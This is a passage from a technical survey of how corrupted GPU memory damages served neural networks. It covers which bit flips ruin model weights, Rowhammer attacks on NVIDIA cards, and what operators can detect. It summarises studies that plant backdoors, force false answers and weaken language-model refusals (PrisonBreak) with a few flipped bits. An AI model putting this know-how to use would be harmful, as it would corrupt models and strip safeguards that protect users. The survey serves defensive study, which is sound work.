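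Stopping the replica doesn't always remove the weights either. *Tangram* (2025), a research system, keeps a model's weights in GPU memory after the replica stops so that the next replica can start sooner.

When traffic rises, a service adds replicas. If these load their weights from disk, the corrupted replica handles a smaller share of the traffic, such as 20% with five replicas instead of 25% with four. But a new server can also copy its weights from one that is already running, as LMSYS (2025) describes for SGLang and vLLM's *RFork Guide* describes for Huawei's Ascend chips. This is attractive because it is fast. *Cloudburst* gives 1.8 TB/s for NVLink, NVIDIA's direct link between GPUs, and at that rate 14 GB would take about 8 milliseconds to copy. If the running server has corrupted weights, the new one receives them too, and the damage spreads as the service grows.

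Other systems start new replicas from a saved copy, which is safe if it dates from before the attack. In a system built by Kim and colleagues, the first server to load a model also puts the weights in a memory pool that other servers can read. It does this during start-up, before handling any requests, and nothing changes the stored copy afterward. *NVIDIA Dynamo Snapshot* (Saereesthitipitak, Feigin and colleagues, 2026) describes restoring replicas from an image of a server that has finished starting up. Operators should take this image before the server accepts requests from strangers.

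#### Switching models and sleeping

A GPU may have room for only one of the models an operator wants to offer. Switching models by reloading takes from 30 to more than 100 seconds, according to vLLM (2025). vLLM's sleep mode is faster and frees the GPU's memory without stopping the server. Its two levels have opposite effects on corruption.

vLLM's *Sleep Mode* explains that level 1 copies the weights from the GPU to host memory and puts them back when the server wakes. Any wrong values would come back with them. Level 2 discards the weights, and the operator then has the server reload them from the original files. This removes corruption from the weights themselves, but level 2 saves and restores other data that the model set up while loading, such as the tables it uses to track the positions of words. If the faulty write hit one of those tables, the error would survive. Operators can also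 exempt chosen weights from being discarded, and errors in those would survive too.

#### Updates

In a rolling update, the operator replaces replicas with a new version a few at a time. According to NVIDIA's *ModelExpress*, each new replica has to be filled with weights, so changing the model normally removes the corruption.

Triton does not reload a model when an operator changes only its number of instances. If Triton is set to watch the model files and a reload fails, it keeps serving the old model. A log entry that records an update is therefore weak evidence that the server has fresh weights.

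### Conversations and their caches

Damage to a language model's KV cache lasts longer than damage to intermediate results but not as long as damage to weights. A wrong value in the cache usually affects one conversation and disappears when the server reuses the space. It can affect more conversations if it is in a block that several requests share, and many services create such blocks by starting every conversation with the same instructions. Horvath and colleagues note that a fault in this shared opening can persist.

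The server computes the cache from the weights, so if the weights are corrupted, anything it adds to the cache during the attack may also be wrong. A restart normally clears the part of the cache in GPU memory, and both of vLLM's sleep levels discard it. But some operators also keep cached data in host memory or a separate store so that servers can reuse it later.

vLLM finds reusable data by comparing identifiers, and its documentation warns that these do not depend on the weights. A server with freshly loaded weights could therefore pick up data that the corrupted model had computed, and give a wrong answer even though every weight is correct. vLLM clears such stores by default when it goes to sleep, but operators can turn this off. After a suspected attack, they should empty any separate store as well as reload the weights.

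## How much harm does changing the weights do?

Changing a model's weights does harm only if its answers get worse, and some changes make almost no difference. Guo and colleagues compared the accuracy of four image classifiers before and after an attack.

### Four image classifiers on an A100

On the A100 under vGPU, ResNet-18 and VGG-19 classified images from CIFAR-10, which has 10 categories, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time. ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT) classified images from ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 categories, making chance accuracy 0.1%.

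The researchers overwrote between 10% and 100% of the weights in the first layer and left the other layers unchanged. The controlled attack used injected code to set these weights to a large value, while the uncontrolled attack used reused code to set them to a small value.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Controlled, 10% of layer | Controlled, 100% | Uncontrolled, 10% | Uncontrolled, 50% | Uncontrolled, 100% |
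|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 87.37% | 10.00% | 10.00% | 87.14% | 81.65% | 10.83% |
| VGG-19 | 83.56% | 13.46% | 9.66% | 74.90% | 59.01% | 10.00% |
| ResNet-50 | 84.97% | 58.21% | 44.35% | 84.93% | 80.64% | 65.33% |
| ViT | 93.64% | 0.09% | 0.09% | 92.78% | 90.33% | 88.54% |

In the standard ResNet-18, a tenth of the first layer is about 941 of the network's 11.7 million weights, or 0.008%. Overwriting that share with a large number reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to exactly 10.00%, the score a network would get by giving the same answer for every picture. Overwriting the rest of the layer made it no worse. ResNet-50 still classified 44% of pictures correctly after the researchers had overwritten its whole first layer, and they don't explain why it held up so much better.

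The uncontrolled attack is weaker but can still do harm. When it changed 10% of the layer, three of the networks stayed within one percentage point of their clean accuracy, but VGG-19 lost almost nine points. When it changed the whole layer, both CIFAR-10 networks fell to about the level of guessing. An attacker may need several malicious requests to overwrite that many weights, because each request can only put a limited amount of data on the stack. Guo and colleagues describe accuracy under this attack as largely unaffected, which is fair for the three networks at 10% but not for the larger losses.

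The researchers also attacked three versions of Google's Flan-T5 language model and tested them on MMLU, which has four options per question. They report that controlled writes reduced all three to random guessing, but they give figures only for uncontrolled writes. Overwriting all the targeted weights this way lowered Flan-T5-Large from 42.0% to 35.0%, Flan-T5-Base from 34.2% to 29.5%, and Flan-T5-Small from 29.5% to 28.2%. Guessing would score 25%, so the smallest model's score could not drop much.

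All of these models are old and small by current standards, and even Flan-T5-Large has fewer than a billion weights. The tests also provide little information about damage elsewhere in a network. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) caused faults in the calculations of six small language models on an A100 and found that the effects differed greatly between layers. In Llama 3.2 3B, faults in the first layer led to wrong output almost 30% of the time, far more often than faults in the middle and later layers. If faults in stored weights have similar effects, an attack on the first layer may do more damage than a write to a random location.

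### Why the value matters more than the number of weights

Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. Suppose a unit has 1,000 inputs, all equal to 1, and each weight is randomly either 0.03125 or −0.03125. The positive and negative terms mostly cancel, so the sum is usually within 2 of zero, and it can never exceed 31.25. If an attacker sets 100 of the weights to zero, the sum typically changes by about 0.3. Setting one weight to 2,048 makes the sum roughly 2,048, and the other 999 weights then have no noticeable effect.

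This explains the gap between the controlled and uncontrolled results. If the weights are in a floating-point format, an attacker who can only flip bits can also produce a large number.

Half precision, a common floating-point format, uses 16 bits per number: one for the sign, five for an exponent and ten for a fraction. For ordinary values, the number is

± (1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 15)

The weight 0.03125 is 2⁻⁵, so its fraction is 0 and its stored exponent is 10, or 01010 in binary. The first of those five bits is worth 16. Flipping it changes the exponent from 10 to 26 and the weight from 2⁻⁵ to 2¹¹, which is 2,048. The weight has grown by a factor of 65,536. The other bits do much less:

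| Bit flipped | New value of 0.03125 |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.03125 |
| Exponent, worth 16 | 2,048 |
| Exponent, worth 8 | 0.000122 |
| Exponent, worth 4 | 0.5 |
| Exponent, worth 2 | 0.0078 |
| Exponent, worth 1 | 0.0625 |
| Largest fraction bit | 0.0469 |
| Smallest fraction bit | 0.03128 |

Almost all trained weights are smaller than 2 in magnitude, so their top exponent bit is 0. Flipping that bit makes the weight much larger, or turns it into infinity or an error value.

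Many current language models use bfloat16 instead, which also has 16 bits but uses eight of them for the exponent. The same flip in bfloat16 turns 0.03125 into about 10³⁷. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), a study of how errors spread through language models, found bfloat16 more vulnerable than half precision for this reason. In half precision, flipping the top exponent bit lowered the language model Phi's score to 62.79 on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions. Flipping other bits left the score between 80.46 and 92.89.

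Chai and colleagues found the same pattern with 32-bit numbers. They flipped bits in GPU registers during a calculation, so the faults were temporary. Flipping the top exponent bit caused wrong output without an error message in up to 24% of runs, while flipping the lowest bits did so in less than 1%. Flipping the sign bit mattered far less than flipping the top exponent bit, because later steps in the network often cancelled the effect.

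### Quantised weights

Quantised formats limit the size of each weight. Suppose the largest weight in a group stored as eight-bit integers (INT8) is 0.5. The group's scale factor is then 0.5 / 127 ≈ 0.0039, so the format stores a weight of 0.03125 as 8. Flipping the top bit, which is worth −128, changes 8 to −120, and the weight becomes about −0.47, 15 times its original size. An attacker who can write any value still can't move a weight in this group beyond about ±0.5 without changing the scale.

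Quantisation gives some protection. Chen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which attackers needed 2 to 23 times as many bit flips to do the same damage to a quantised network. But the scale factor is a weak point, especially in four-bit formats.

*Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) describes two such formats for current hardware, MXFP4 and NVFP4. Both store each weight as 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign, and multiply it by a shared scale. In MXFP4, 32 weights share one scale, which is a power of two with an eight-bit exponent. If the scale is less than 1, as is usual for small weights, flipping its top bit multiplies all 32 weights by 2¹²⁸. In NVFP4, 16 weights share a scale with a shorter exponent, and flipping the top exponent bit typically makes them 256 times larger or smaller. NVFP4 also has a 32-bit scale for the whole tensor, so changing it can affect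 every weight in the tensor. These factors come from the format definitions rather than from a tested attack.

### One bit in a current language model

Large language models have billions of weights, and changing one usually makes no difference. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials in which researchers flipped random bits in an INT8 version of OPT-125M, a small language model. They flipped about three bits in every 10,000, or roughly 200,000 per trial. Most trials left the model close to normal, but 26 (5.2%) were catastrophic. When the researchers repeated individual flips from such trials, they found that a single flip could ruin the model.

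An attacker who knows the weights can look for such a bit in advance. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (*SBFA*, 2025), a different team from the one that attacked the A100, did this for seven language models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. With the weights stored in bfloat16, flipping one bit reduced every model's accuracy to 0% on samples from two tests, including MMLU. Qwen3-14B, for example, had scored 77% on MMLU before the flip. The researchers found 40 bits in that model, out of some 237 billion, that could each push accuracy below the level of guessing if flipped alone.

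They also attacked INT8 versions of the seven models on both tests. When they changed only the eight-bit weights, a single flip was enough in 11 of the 14 cases, and the other three took between three and seven flips. Quantisation therefore does not protect a current language model against an attacker who can choose the right weight.

These results also qualify the rule about large values, because a modest change can ruin a model if it hits a weight on which the rest of the calculation depends heavily. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan accepted only flips that left the altered weight within the normal range for its layer, so a search for unusually large weights would miss them. An attacker who doesn't know the weights' values can't easily find such a sensitive weight, and is better off writing large numbers.

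Some models are more fragile than others. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, used five methods to choose 64 bits each in INT8 versions of three language models, then flipped the bits one at a time. In Mistral-7B, 62 of the 64 bits chosen by one method each at least halved accuracy when flipped. The same method found no bit in Gemma-2-2B that reduced accuracy by a tenth or more, although another method found three that at least halved it.

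### Loud and quiet damage

Damage to a model's weights is loud if it makes the model produce nonsense, which everyone can see. It is quiet if the model gives fluent but wrong answers, whether always or only in certain situations, and it can then go on doing harm for much longer.

The one-bit attacks are easy to notice. Random guessing on MMLU would score about 25%, so a score of 0% suggests that the model had stopped giving valid answers at all. In *SilentStriker*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tried to lower accuracy without making the damage so obvious. They flipped 50 bits in an INT8 version of Llama 3.1 8B, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 65.7% to 7.6%. Another language model graded how natural the text sounded on a scale from 0 to 100, and the grade fell only from 66.0 to 61.1. An earlier attack had reduced both the accuracy and the grade to zero.

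#### False answers to chosen questions

In *TFL*, a later study, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) made models give false answers to two particular questions. One version of Qwen3-8B named William Henry Harrison as the first president of the United States. In the main tests, 3 to 14 bit flips were enough for both questions. Plausible false answers took fewer flips than implausible ones. Harrison took one flip, while the unrelated name "Sakiko" took eight.

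The attack may have had more than a small effect on unrelated questions, although the researchers describe the effect as small. After the attack, the INT8 version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 36% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. Xu and colleagues measured 74.8% for the same model before any attack. The two teams may have tested it differently, since the attacked model did better on another test than Xu and colleagues' unattacked one. Still, a gap that large suggests that the model had forgotten, or could no longer retrieve, many facts besides who the first president was.

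#### A backdoor in a robot

In the clearest example of hidden damage, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FlipVLA*, flipped 68 bits in each of two models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In simulated tasks, the altered models worked almost normally until a chosen object came into view, and then failed. The attack succeeded in 90% to 100% of cases, while the models' task success rate without the object fell by at most 1.5 percentage points.

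In one set of tests the trigger was a red mug, and the robot never completed its task when the mug was in its standard position. Green, blue and yellow mugs had little effect, with success rates between 92% and 99%, but an orange mug reduced success to between 65% and 83%. An operator might therefore see unexplained failures around similar objects without ever having seen the trigger.

#### Weakened refusals

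Companies train language models to refuse harmful requests, and this training is fragile too. *PrisonBreak* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2024) weakened the refusals of ten open language models with 5 to 25 bit flips, with little effect on their ordinary performance. Accidental faults can also weaken refusals. In the experiments with electromagnetic pulses, damage to one layer of a small Llama model removed most of its refusals. The victims may be people other than the user, and a user who wanted a harmful answer would have no reason to report it.

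#### Answers that don't end

Some damage affects the length of answers more than their content. Mixture-of-experts models contain many smaller networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (Lin, Zheng et al., 2026) found that certain experts are closely involved in ending an answer. Flipping three bits for each of those experts made the models keep generating text, often until they reached the limit of 1,024 tokens.

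After 111 bit flips, Mistral's Mixtral model wrote answers about 26 times as long in a test of sorting news stories by subject, while its accuracy fell only from 83.8% to 80.0%. DeepSeek-V2-Lite fared much worse, and it mostly produced nonsense under the heavier version of the attack. Customers who pay by the token would pay for the extra text, and other users would wait longer, as in an energy-latency attack.

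### What the attacker has to know

Most studies of targeted changes assume that the attacker knows the weights' values, so such changes are most plausible against open models. The attacks on the A100 did not require knowing the values.

Keeping a customised model's weights private may not protect it. Wang and colleagues chose bits using only a public language model, then flipped the corresponding bits in models that other developers had built from it by adding vision. All 64 bits that one method chose in Llama-2-7B at least halved the accuracy of three such models. *Invisible Hands* (2025) describes an attack on language models that assumes only a public architecture. Chen and colleagues also needed only the architecture for their attack on compiled code, which reduced networks to guessing with an average of 1.4 flips.

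The small number of flips matters less for a remote attacker than for one using Rowhammer, which disturbs memory cells by rapidly accessing neighbouring ones. Researchers usually have Rowhammer in mind, and they count flips because each one is hard to produce that way. A remote attacker with a controlled write could change 50 weights as easily as one. The difficulty is precision, because aim good enough to ruin a layer would probably not be good enough to plant a backdoor. An eight-byte write also covers eight INT8 weights, so an attacker who wants to change only one has to know the values of the other seven.

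An uncontrolled write is poorly suited to causing damage that goes unnoticed, because the attacker can't choose the new value. None of these studies planted a backdoor or a false answer through a faulty GPU kernel, but there is no obvious reason an attacker couldn't do so with an open model, a known memory layout and a controlled write.

### What an operator would notice

Operators rarely know how accurate a model is while it is in use, because nobody has checked whether its answers are correct. They see only indirect signs, such as complaints, crashes, costs and changes in the mix of answers.

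| Damage | What users get | What might alert the operator |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier collapses | Valid category names, mostly wrong | One category suddenly becomes far more common |
| A language model collapses | Nonsense, blank or repeated text | Complaints within minutes, or numerical errors in the log |
| Fluent wrong answers | Text that sounds normal | A test with known answers |
| A false answer to one question | Normal answers to most other questions | A user who knows the right answer |
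| A backdoor | Normal behaviour until the trigger appears | Failures that share an unusual detail |
| Weakened refusals | Normal answers to ordinary requests | A test with requests that the model should refuse |
| Answers that don't end | Often sensible text, but far too much of it | Longer answers, higher bills, slower service |

Even a complete collapse is less obvious in a classifier than in a language model. Each visitor to the photograph site might assume the site had made a mistake, and the operator would have to look at many answers to see that it was now labelling every photo a tench.

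Language models can show a milder version of the same symptom. Wang and colleagues found at least 14 single-bit flips in Llama-2-7B that made the model give the same answer to more than half of a set of multiple-choice questions, yet reduced its accuracy by less than a tenth. An operator who monitored only accuracy would probably have missed the problem.

Operators can check for moderate damage by sending the server a fixed set of inputs and comparing the replies with earlier ones. VGG-19 lost 8.66 percentage points of accuracy in the mildest uncontrolled attack, so at least 8.66% of its answers changed. With 50 randomly chosen pictures, the chance that no answer changes is at most 0.9134⁵⁰, or about 1%. The same test would probably miss the mildest attack on ResNet-50, but that attack lowered accuracy by only 0.04 points.

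A test like this can't reveal a backdoor unless one of the inputs contains the trigger. Adding more ordinary pictures doesn't help, because the altered model handles them correctly.

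## What can attackers with other kinds of access do?

A remote requester can only send data to the model server, so they need a bug in the server's GPU code to turn that data into a memory write. An attacker who can run a program on the same GPU doesn't need one, because they can attack the memory chips instead.

Attackers can use Rowhammer to change bits in another program's memory. Each memory cell stores a bit as electrical charge, which the chip has to refresh many times a second. Rapid, repeated access to one row of cells drains some charge from the rows next to it, and a cell that loses enough charge before the next refresh changes its value. Page tables stop programs from accessing each other's memory, but they don't prevent this damage because the attacker accesses only their own memory.

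### Flipping one bit of a neighbour's weights

Researchers have studied Rowhammer on ordinary computer memory since 2014. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, produced the first bit flips in the memory of a separate graphics card, an RTX A6000. This workstation card, which cloud companies also rent out, has 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. They found eight flips in four of its banks, which are sections of a memory chip.

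Lin and colleagues reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% by flipping a single bit in one of its weights. They flipped the top exponent bit, which does the most damage in half precision. All five classifiers they attacked fell below 1% accuracy.

The attacker can't choose which cells flip, because that depends on tiny differences between cells. They first hammer memory of their own to find weak cells, and then have to get the victim's weights placed there. A remote attacker would instead have to find the weights' addresses.

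The number of flips also matters because only some are useful to an attacker. If flips are spread evenly over bit positions, one in 16 hits the top exponent bit of a half-precision weight. Eight flips would hit that bit 0.5 times on average, and a hit is useful only if it changes the bit from 0 to 1. A card with thousands of weak cells gives an attacker far more choice.

The attack doesn't require administrator rights or a bug in the victim's software. But the attacker's and victim's programs must share a GPU, for example by taking turns on it, and error-correcting code (ECC) must be off. ECC uses extra memory bits to detect or repair flipped bits, and it would have repaired all eight flips.

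### From weights to page tables

In April 2026, three teams announced attacks that used flipped bits to take over the whole machine. The attacker corrupts their own page table rather than a neighbour's data, so that one of their addresses points to another part of the page table. They can then edit the table to give their program access to any memory on the GPU, including other programs' weights. Since entries in the table can also refer to the host's memory, the attack can spread to the host.

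*Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) describes two of these attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge. Both gave the attacker control of the host's memory, but only with the IOMMU disabled. The IOMMU is a hardware unit that limits which parts of host memory a device can access, and it is off by default on many computers. GeForge produced 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060 and 202 on an A6000, and in a demonstration on the RTX 3060 it gave the attacker root (full administrator) access. Guo and Zhang, who worked on the 2024 study of the remote attack, also worked on GeForge.

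The third attack also works with the IOMMU on. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used the small part of host memory that the GPU must still reach to communicate with its driver. They found dozens of places where the driver used values from that memory without checking them. Changing one such value made the driver overwrite operating system memory, which gave them root access. The flaws were present in driver versions 545.23.08 to 580.95.05.

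This last step does depend on software bugs, but in NVIDIA's driver rather than the model server. NVIDIA could fix them, which would protect the host but would not stop the attacker from controlling the GPU's memory.

GPUBreach works only if ECC is off and the attacker has learned some of the operating system's addresses by other means. It also needs unified virtual memory, which moves data automatically between the host and the GPU. NVIDIA disables unified virtual memory when several virtual machines take turns on a GPU under vGPU, so the attack does not work there. Although vGPU can therefore make a server harder to attack from a neighbouring program, it also leaves addresses predictable, which can make the server easier to attack with a request.

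### Changing the code instead of the weights

An attacker who can write to any GPU memory could overwrite a model's weights directly. PyTorch relies on NVIDIA's cuBLAS library for much of its arithmetic, and the library's instructions sit in GPU memory while a model runs. Lin and colleagues instead changed this code, which uses the weights, by disabling a single branch, an instruction that decides which step runs next.

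| Classifier | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.68% | 0.12% | +1.26% |
| VGG-16 | 72.20% | 0.10% | −4.32% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.28% | 0.10% | −6.62% |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.20% | 0.10% | −2.92% |
| Inception v3 | 69.90% | 0.10% | −6.64% |

The same change ruined all five networks because they all used the same code. An attacker who targets weights has to plan for each model separately, while this attacker mainly needs to know the victim's versions of PyTorch and cuBLAS.

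They also need to find the right branch. The researchers counted 5,436 in the cuBLAS code, and in 1,000 attempts at random they did not find one that damaged every network. A systematic search, which repeatedly disabled large parts of the code to see which parts mattered, took less than two hours. An attacker can run this search in advance on their own machine.

An integrity check, which compares the weights in memory with a trusted fingerprint, would not detect this attack because every weight still has its correct value. The attack makes the GPU do the wrong arithmetic with those weights. An operator would also have to check the code in GPU memory, which NVIDIA gives users no ordinary way to read.

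The researchers call the attack stealthy, but it would evade only some kinds of monitoring. The server does not crash, it still returns valid category names, and its speed barely changes. But a classifier that is right once in a thousand times would fail any test with known answers, such as the 50-picture test described earlier. A subtler change to the code might pass such a test, but Lin and colleagues looked for the branch that did the most damage.

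A remote attacker may also be able to tamper with code. Guo and colleagues found that code pages are writable, so a controlled write triggered by a request could in principle alter the same branch. Nobody has published a test of this. An operator who defends against remote attacks only by checking weights would still be exposed to code tampering.

An attacker with access to all GPU memory can also steal data from it. Lin and colleagues copied the weights of a language model from a running server. They also recovered a secret key from NVIDIA's encryption library in 44 of 1,000 attempts, even though each key stayed in memory for less than a millisecond.

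### Attacks that get past ECC

Until August 2026, turning on ECC stopped every published Rowhammer attack on GPUs. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) overcame ECC by hammering more intensively, which produced enough bit flips for several to fall close together.

The tested cards appear to store one byte of ECC for every 16 bytes of data. If one bit in such a group flips, the hardware repairs it. If two flip, the hardware detects the error but cannot repair it. Three flips can look exactly like one flip somewhere else, in which case the hardware wrongly flips a fourth bit and reports the data as correct.

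The researchers first measured bit flips with ECC off, in four banks on each of four NVIDIA Ampere cards. The last two columns give the time an attacker would need to gain control of GPU memory, including the search for a suitable flip.

| Card | Flips per GB | 16-byte groups with two flips | Groups with three flips | Time with GPUHammer's method | Time with GPUThor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 13 | 0 | 6.9 hours | 1.2 minutes |
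| RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 15 | 0 | 4.1 hours | 1.2 minutes |
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 306 | 2 | 6.9 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 53 | 0 | 21.9 hours | 1.1 minutes |

They then turned ECC on, but only on the A6000, because the other three cards belonged to a cloud company that did not let customers change the setting. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports that the takeover worked on all four cards with ECC on, but the paper demonstrates this only on the A6000.

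Hammering four banks of the A6000 with ECC on caused 94 errors that the hardware detected but could not repair, and one silent error. On this card, each detected error stops every program on the GPU until someone resets the GPU. An attacker could cause about one such error per hour. Lin and colleagues estimate that, with a typical repair time of 0.3 hours, the machine would be out of service for about 5.5 hours a day. A co-tenant can therefore stop a model server from working without changing any weights.

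An attacker could also use either kind of error to gain root on the host. The silent error worked even with the IOMMU on, by the same route as GPUBreach. The detected errors worked only with the IOMMU off, because the GPU stops about 10 milliseconds after detecting an error, too soon for the longer attack on the driver to finish. Preparation took about four days, and the final stage took less than two minutes.

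The attacker had the GPU to themselves in these tests, so the results do not directly show that a co-tenant could change a neighbour's weights with ECC on. The silent error suggests it is possible, because the same three flips in a group of weights would corrupt them without an error message. It was the only such error in the four banks tested. The card has about 384 banks, so there may be many more, but one case is too few for a good estimate.

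### Which GPUs are affected?

All the cards on which these teams reported flips belong to the Ampere generation and use GDDR6. Lin and colleagues also tried GPUThor on the A10, another Ampere card with GDDR6, but found no flips. They also found none on a laptop RTX 3080, the L4, the L40, several newer workstation cards, the RTX 4090 or the A30.

The A30 uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the type in NVIDIA's main data-centre GPUs. The GPUHammer team had earlier found no flips on an A100, which also uses HBM. So the evidence for Rowhammer does not cover the card on which Guo and colleagues attacked neural networks. The Next Web reports that the researchers found no flips on GDDR7, a newer memory type, but operators should treat GDDR7 as untested because the paper does not list any GDDR7 card among those tested.

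The unaffected cards may still be vulnerable. The researchers tested only 1 GB on each, and they think these cards might have different built-in defences that would require a more sophisticated attack. Later attacks can find far more flips on the same model of card. On the A6000, GPUHammer found eight flips in four banks in 2025, and GPUThor found 57,247 in four banks a year later. GPUThor also notes that server GPUs such as the A100 use ECC of similar strength, so three flips in one group would defeat it there too, if an attacker could cause them.

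NVIDIA published new guidance in August 2026, which OSG (2026), a network that pools computers for scientific research, summarised for its members. NVIDIA recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, watching for memory errors and unexpected resets, and reviewing who shares each GPU. It also suggests using data-centre products where security matters most. OSG warns that ECC alone is not a complete defence and that a driver update does not fully fix a hardware problem.

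### Chips whose CPU and GPU share memory

In many laptops and small devices, the CPU and GPU are on one chip and share memory. The GPU can save time by reading weights where the CPU loaded them instead of copying them. An attack on the CPU's memory then also affects the GPU's results.

In *BridgeHammer*, Wang, Roy and Fei (2026) planted a backdoor in networks running on the integrated GPU of an Intel Core i7-8700. The attacker runs an ordinary program on the same computer and has no access to the GPU. They map the weak cells in the computer's memory and design a backdoor around the bit flips those cells can produce. When the victim loads its network, the attacker pauses it, arranges for the chosen weights to be placed on the weak cells, and flips the bits before the network processes its first image.

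The researchers tested three networks, each in an eight-bit and a 32-bit version, and flipped between 70 and 1,701 bits per network. On average, the altered networks gave the attacker's answer for 88.9% of pictures containing the trigger. They classified 86.3% of ordinary pictures correctly, down from about 92% before the attack. The drop in accuracy ranged from half a percentage point for the eight-bit VGG-16 to 11 points for the 32-bit ResNet-50. An operator with a reliable earlier measurement might notice the larger drops.

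This damage is much more precise than what Guo and colleagues achieved, but the attacker must know the model and its software, be able to read the weight file, and be able to pause the victim program. Linux normally lets one program pause another only if both run under the same user account or the first has special rights. An attacker with this access may have simpler ways to interfere with the server.

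Wang and colleagues also built a defence. Once the weights are in place, and just before processing the first picture, the program computes a fingerprint of them and compares it with one made in advance. If the two differ, the program stops. The check took 2.42 milliseconds for the smallest network, with 262 KiB of weights, and 206 milliseconds for one with 24.3 MiB. At the latter rate, checking a language model with 14 GB of weights would take nearly two minutes, although faster code could probably reduce that.

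The check detects changes made during loading, which is when BridgeHammer makes them. It runs only once, so it would miss later changes, including any that a request causes.

### Theft from the bus and tampered software

Someone who owns the machine or can open it can tamper with the weights, as in the experiments with electromagnetic pulses, or steal them. In *Hermes Attack*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) connected a commercial analyser to the PCIe link and recorded the unencrypted traffic while a network classified one picture.

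Only 1% to 2% of the recorded packets were useful, and many arrived out of order. The researchers had to work out NVIDIA's undocumented command formats before they could tell weights from other data. After that, they could rebuild a whole network in 5 to 17 minutes. They did this for three networks on three GeForce cards, and each copy matched the original's accuracy exactly on 10,000 test images.

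Hermes changes nothing in the victim's memory, so later users still get correct answers. Zhu and colleagues assume the attacker is a customer who has bought a device with a private model inside and wants to avoid the yearly licence fee. But a stolen copy could also help with tampering, because it contains the weight values needed to plan a backdoor. If the supplier puts the same model in every device, a thief could use one device to plan an attack on the others.

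A supplier of serving software can interfere with a model without touching the hardware. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) built a malicious extension for ONNX Runtime, a program that trains and runs neural networks. An operator might install such an extension to make models run faster. The extension could alter weights during training and change a finished model's answers, and the malware scanners the researchers tried did not detect it. It needs no memory bug because the operator has already given it access to the data.

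### What each attacker gives up

The table compares these positions. The first row describes the attack by Guo and colleagues, with the bug they planted.

| Position | Access needed | Software bug needed? | Knowledge needed | Result shown | Hardware tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote requester | Sending requests | Yes, in a GPU kernel that requests reach | Weight layout and code address | Several networks reduced to guessing | A100 |
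| Co-tenant, GPUHammer | Own code on the same GPU; ECC off | No | Which cells flip, and how to place the victim's weights there | Accuracy cut from 80% to 0.1% | A6000 |
| Program on the GPU, GDDRHammer and GeForge | Own code on the GPU; IOMMU off | No | Which cells flip, and where page tables go | Control of host memory | RTX 3060 and A6000 |
| Program on the GPU, GPUBreach | Own code on the GPU; ECC off | Only to take over the host with the IOMMU on | As above; for code tampering, also the library version | Accuracy cut to 0.1%; root on the host | A6000 |
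| Program on the GPU, GPUThor | Own code on the GPU; ECC can be on | Only to take over the host with the IOMMU on | Which groups of cells flip together | Repeated crashes; root on the host | A6000 with ECC on; four cards with it off |
| Program on the CPU, BridgeHammer | Own program on the computer; ability to read the weight file and pause the victim | No | Model, software and weak cells | Backdoor that worked 88.9% of the time | Intel Core i7-8700 |
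| Owner of the hardware, Hermes | Physical access and a bus analyser | No | Command formats | Exact copies of three networks | GT 730, GTX 1080 Ti and RTX 2080 Ti |
| Software supplier, (A)iSpy | An operator who installs the extension | No | How the software handles extensions | Altered training and answers | Not specific to one chip |

The remote requester needs the least access of anyone in the table, but depends on a bug that someone else introduced and that requests can trigger. If the developer fixes the bug, the attack stops working on every updated server. The requester also can't practice on the real machine, except through failed requests.

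The co-tenant has to get a program onto the right GPU, which may cost money and leaves an account that investigators can trace. Once there, they can take their time searching for weak memory cells, and updating the model server doesn't remove those cells. Their attack depends much more on the type of card than the remote requester's does. Moving a service from an A6000 to an A100 would defeat the published Rowhammer attacks, but not the remote attack.

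An attacker may also be able to move from one of these positions to another. A remote requester who gets injected code to run on the GPU is in nearly the same position as a co-tenant, and could in principle start hammering from there. They wouldn't need to hammer to change the weights of the model they have already reached, but doing so might give them access to other programs on the card or to the host. On CPUs, researchers have caused Rowhammer flips over a network and from a web page. Nobody has published a way to cause them in a GPU's own memory using only requests to a model server.

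### Which services run customers' code?

For an operator, the important distinction is between outsiders who can choose the instructions the GPU runs and those who can choose only the data. The photograph site accepts only data, as does a typical hosted language model, where customers send text and the company decides which kernels process it. Users of both services are remote requesters, no matter how many of them share the GPU.

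Companies that rent out GPUs let customers run their own code, as do research networks such as OSG and university clusters. Whether those customers are co-tenants depends on how the provider divides its hardware. Someone who rents a whole card has no co-tenant whose weights they could damage. But Google's Kubernetes service offers time-sharing, in which programs in separate containers take turns on one card, and GPUHammer assumes this arrangement.

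| Service | What outsiders supply | Rowhammer risk to a model on the same GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Website or hosted model | Pictures, text or other data | None shown without first exploiting a bug |
| Rented GPU, one customer per card | Programs | No neighbour's model to attack, but the host may be at risk |
| Rented GPU, shared by time | Programs | Direct, if the card is susceptible |
| Shared research cluster | Programs | Depends on whether jobs share cards and hosts |
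| Platform that hosts customers' models | Weight files, often with code | As for programs, if customers can include their own kernels |

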